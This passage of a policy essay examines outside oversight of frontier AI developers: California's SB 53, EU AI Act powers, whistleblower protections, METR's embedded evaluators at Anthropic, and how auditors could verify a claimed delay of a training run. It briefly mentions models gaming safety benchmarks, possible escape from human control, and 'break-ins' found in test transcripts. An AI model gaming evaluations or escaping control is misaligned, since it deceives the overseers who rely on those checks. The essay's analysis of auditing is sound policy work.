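SB 53 largely lets companies decide what their safety frameworks say, but it makes it harder to weaken them unnoticed. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company is following its framework. A company can still weaken a promise shortly before the promise takes effect, as Anthropic did with its security standard in 2025, but the public should learn of the change within a month.

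The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue came to about $1 million every 11 minutes. At that rate, the largest possible EU fine would be about $1.4 billion, slightly more than the revenue a six-week delay might postpone under the earlier rough estimate.

The EU also has more power to investigate AI developers. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model directly and restrict its sale. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they send detailed safety reports to the Commission and, with some exceptions, have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Most of what companies send under these rules is confidential, so a European official may know much more than the public about whether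 a company is keeping its word.

Employees can report facts that developers are not required to disclose. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous channel inside the company. The protection covers a fairly narrow group, and an engineer who runs the computers might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. A whistleblower can expose a hidden action that every auditor has missed, but only after deciding that something is wrong. Staff who have gradually come to accept a fault, as NASA's did, would not think to report it.

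International agreements have so far added little to outside checks. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A company that signed could therefore postpone outside testing for years without breaking its promise.

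### Proposals for deeper audits

What an evaluator can establish depends heavily on access, as METR's own work shows.

| Access | Example | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Sending queries to a finished model | METR's test of Mythos 5, June 2026 | How the company trains the model and uses it internally |
| Reading the company's internal report | METR's October review | Whatever the company left out |
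| Internal data and interviews | METR's November assessment | Data the company declined to share, and events after the visit |
| Working inside the company | METR's team at Anthropic, announced in October | Anything nobody records or mentions |

An audit's reliability depends on more than access, because a company may falsify what it shows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, an auditor examines one system for a limited time and takes a good deal on trust. At the highest, verification is continuous and would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced, since the upper levels need techniques that do not exist yet. METR's early work was near the bottom of this scale. For its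 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw internal documents, sent the company written questions and interviewed staff. METR said at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

Placing evaluators inside the company is an attempt to improve on earlier outside reviews. Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would do this, and called it the key step in making promises to slow down verifiable. Anthropic announced the first team in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA,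 describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better than those of the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked, and of the November assessment, in which it could redact anything that was not already public.

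Preparing for an outside check can itself expose problems. Anthropic's July search, which found the three break-ins, covered about 141,000 test transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company discovered a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

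Critics doubt that such evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Anthropic invited METR and could ask it to leave, whereas a bank cannot dismiss the government examiners who work in its offices.

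Gyges is right about authority, but the claim that METR is no meaningful check is too strong. METR told the public something about the pace of Anthropic's research that Anthropic's own report had played down. Money is also less of a problem here than it was for Arthur Andersen. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, and it takes no payment from Anthropic for these assessments. But it depends on Anthropic for access and can't do its work without it. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, has other business to protect, as Andersen did. It has been Anthropic's partner since 2025 and helps customers adopt Claude.

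Security is a more practical objection, since every outsider with access to a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses. Having evaluators work on the developer's own machines reduces this risk, because they have less need to copy anything out. It also lets the company see what they are looking at.

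Outside audits are limited more by a shortage of qualified people than by money, because the fees would hardly matter to a company with billions in quarterly revenue. *The situation we are in* describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development, and unable to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. Six people inside a company of more than 5,000 can examine only a few matters closely. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made the related point that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

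Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety benchmark only because its training taught it to game such tests. An accountant can check a balance sheet against accepted rules, but no comparable rules exist for checking a claim that a model is safe. This is a strong argument against treating an auditor's approval as proof of safety, but it has less force against checking facts about what a company did, such as whether it has stopped training a model.

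### Checking that a company has delayed a training run

To verify Anthropic's statement that it has postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, an auditor would have to establish that the company had planned to start in November, that it has not already started, and that it is not doing the same work under another name.

Dated documents would settle whether there was a plan. A company reserves chips, prepares data, sets a budget and assigns staff weeks before it begins a large training run. If records from October show a planned November start, the delay is real, but if they show that the chips were already committed to other work until January, Anthropic has given up nothing by waiting.

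The computing logs would show whether the run has begun. Software on a large cluster records which job used which chips and for how long. Pretraining is hard to hide there because it occupies many chips for weeks and regularly saves copies of the unfinished model. But a company could relabel the run as a series of experiments, or continue training an old model instead of starting a new one. The auditor therefore needs to account for all the company's computing, including what it rents from others.

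Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a million chips, that each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, and that the auditor can account for 97% of their use over six weeks. The other 3% could have performed

30,000 × 10^15 × 3.6 million seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 operations

The auditor could rule out a run of 10^27 operations while missing one about a tenth that size, which would still be just above the threshold at which SB 53 starts to apply.

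The company writes its own logs, so an auditor would want to compare them with records that someone else keeps. Cloud providers' bills show how much computing the company rented, and electricity meters show how much power a data centre used. Neither reveals what the chips were calculating, since serving customers also uses chips and power. An inspector who visits the site can count the machines and look for undeclared ones, which would uncover a hidden cluster but not a hidden job on a declared cluster.

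Staff testimony helps fill this gap. An auditor could interview the engineers who would run the training, separately and privately, and compare their answers. Many people would have to know about a secret run. If 50 people knew, and each had an independent 2% chance of revealing it within six weeks, the chance of it coming out in that time would be about 64%. Their decisions would not be fully independent, because they share an employer and most of them own its shares. On the other hand, now that Anthropic has listed its shares, a false statement about the delay could also mislead investors. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million.

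Some of this checking is already possible. For the November assessment, METR saw how much computing power Anthropic devoted to each kind of training and when new models became available to most of its staff. An embedded team with similar access could probably examine the plans and logs, question the engineers and publish its conclusions. But the assessment covered only the period up to 29 October, a month before Anthropic announced the delay, so it cannot confirm that the run has not started. For now the public must rely mainly on Anthropic's own account, backed by laws against false statements and the chance that an employee would contradict it.

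No outside body keeps a public register of large training runs. In its 2025 advice to the US government, METR suggested preparing to require companies to report runs above a certain size. EU rules already require a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission may learn of a planned run before it finishes, but it could not tell from the notification whether the company had postponed the start.

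An auditor's confirmation would be stronger evidence if the auditor, rather than the company, chose which logs to inspect and whom to interview. Suppose an outsider is 70% confident that an announced delay is real, and that an auditor would confirm a real one 95% of the time. If the auditor chose the logs and interviewees, and would wrongly confirm a fake delay 10% of the time, a confirmation would raise the outsider's confidence to about 96%. If the company chose them, and the auditor would wrongly confirm a fake delay 60% of the time, confidence would rise only to about 79%.

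A vague claim can be hard to check even with full access. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). An auditor can look for a training run that should not have happened, but can't confirm a slowdown without knowing how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone. OpenAI could make such a claim testable by stating in advance how much computing power it will use for training each month and letting an outsider compare that figure with the logs.
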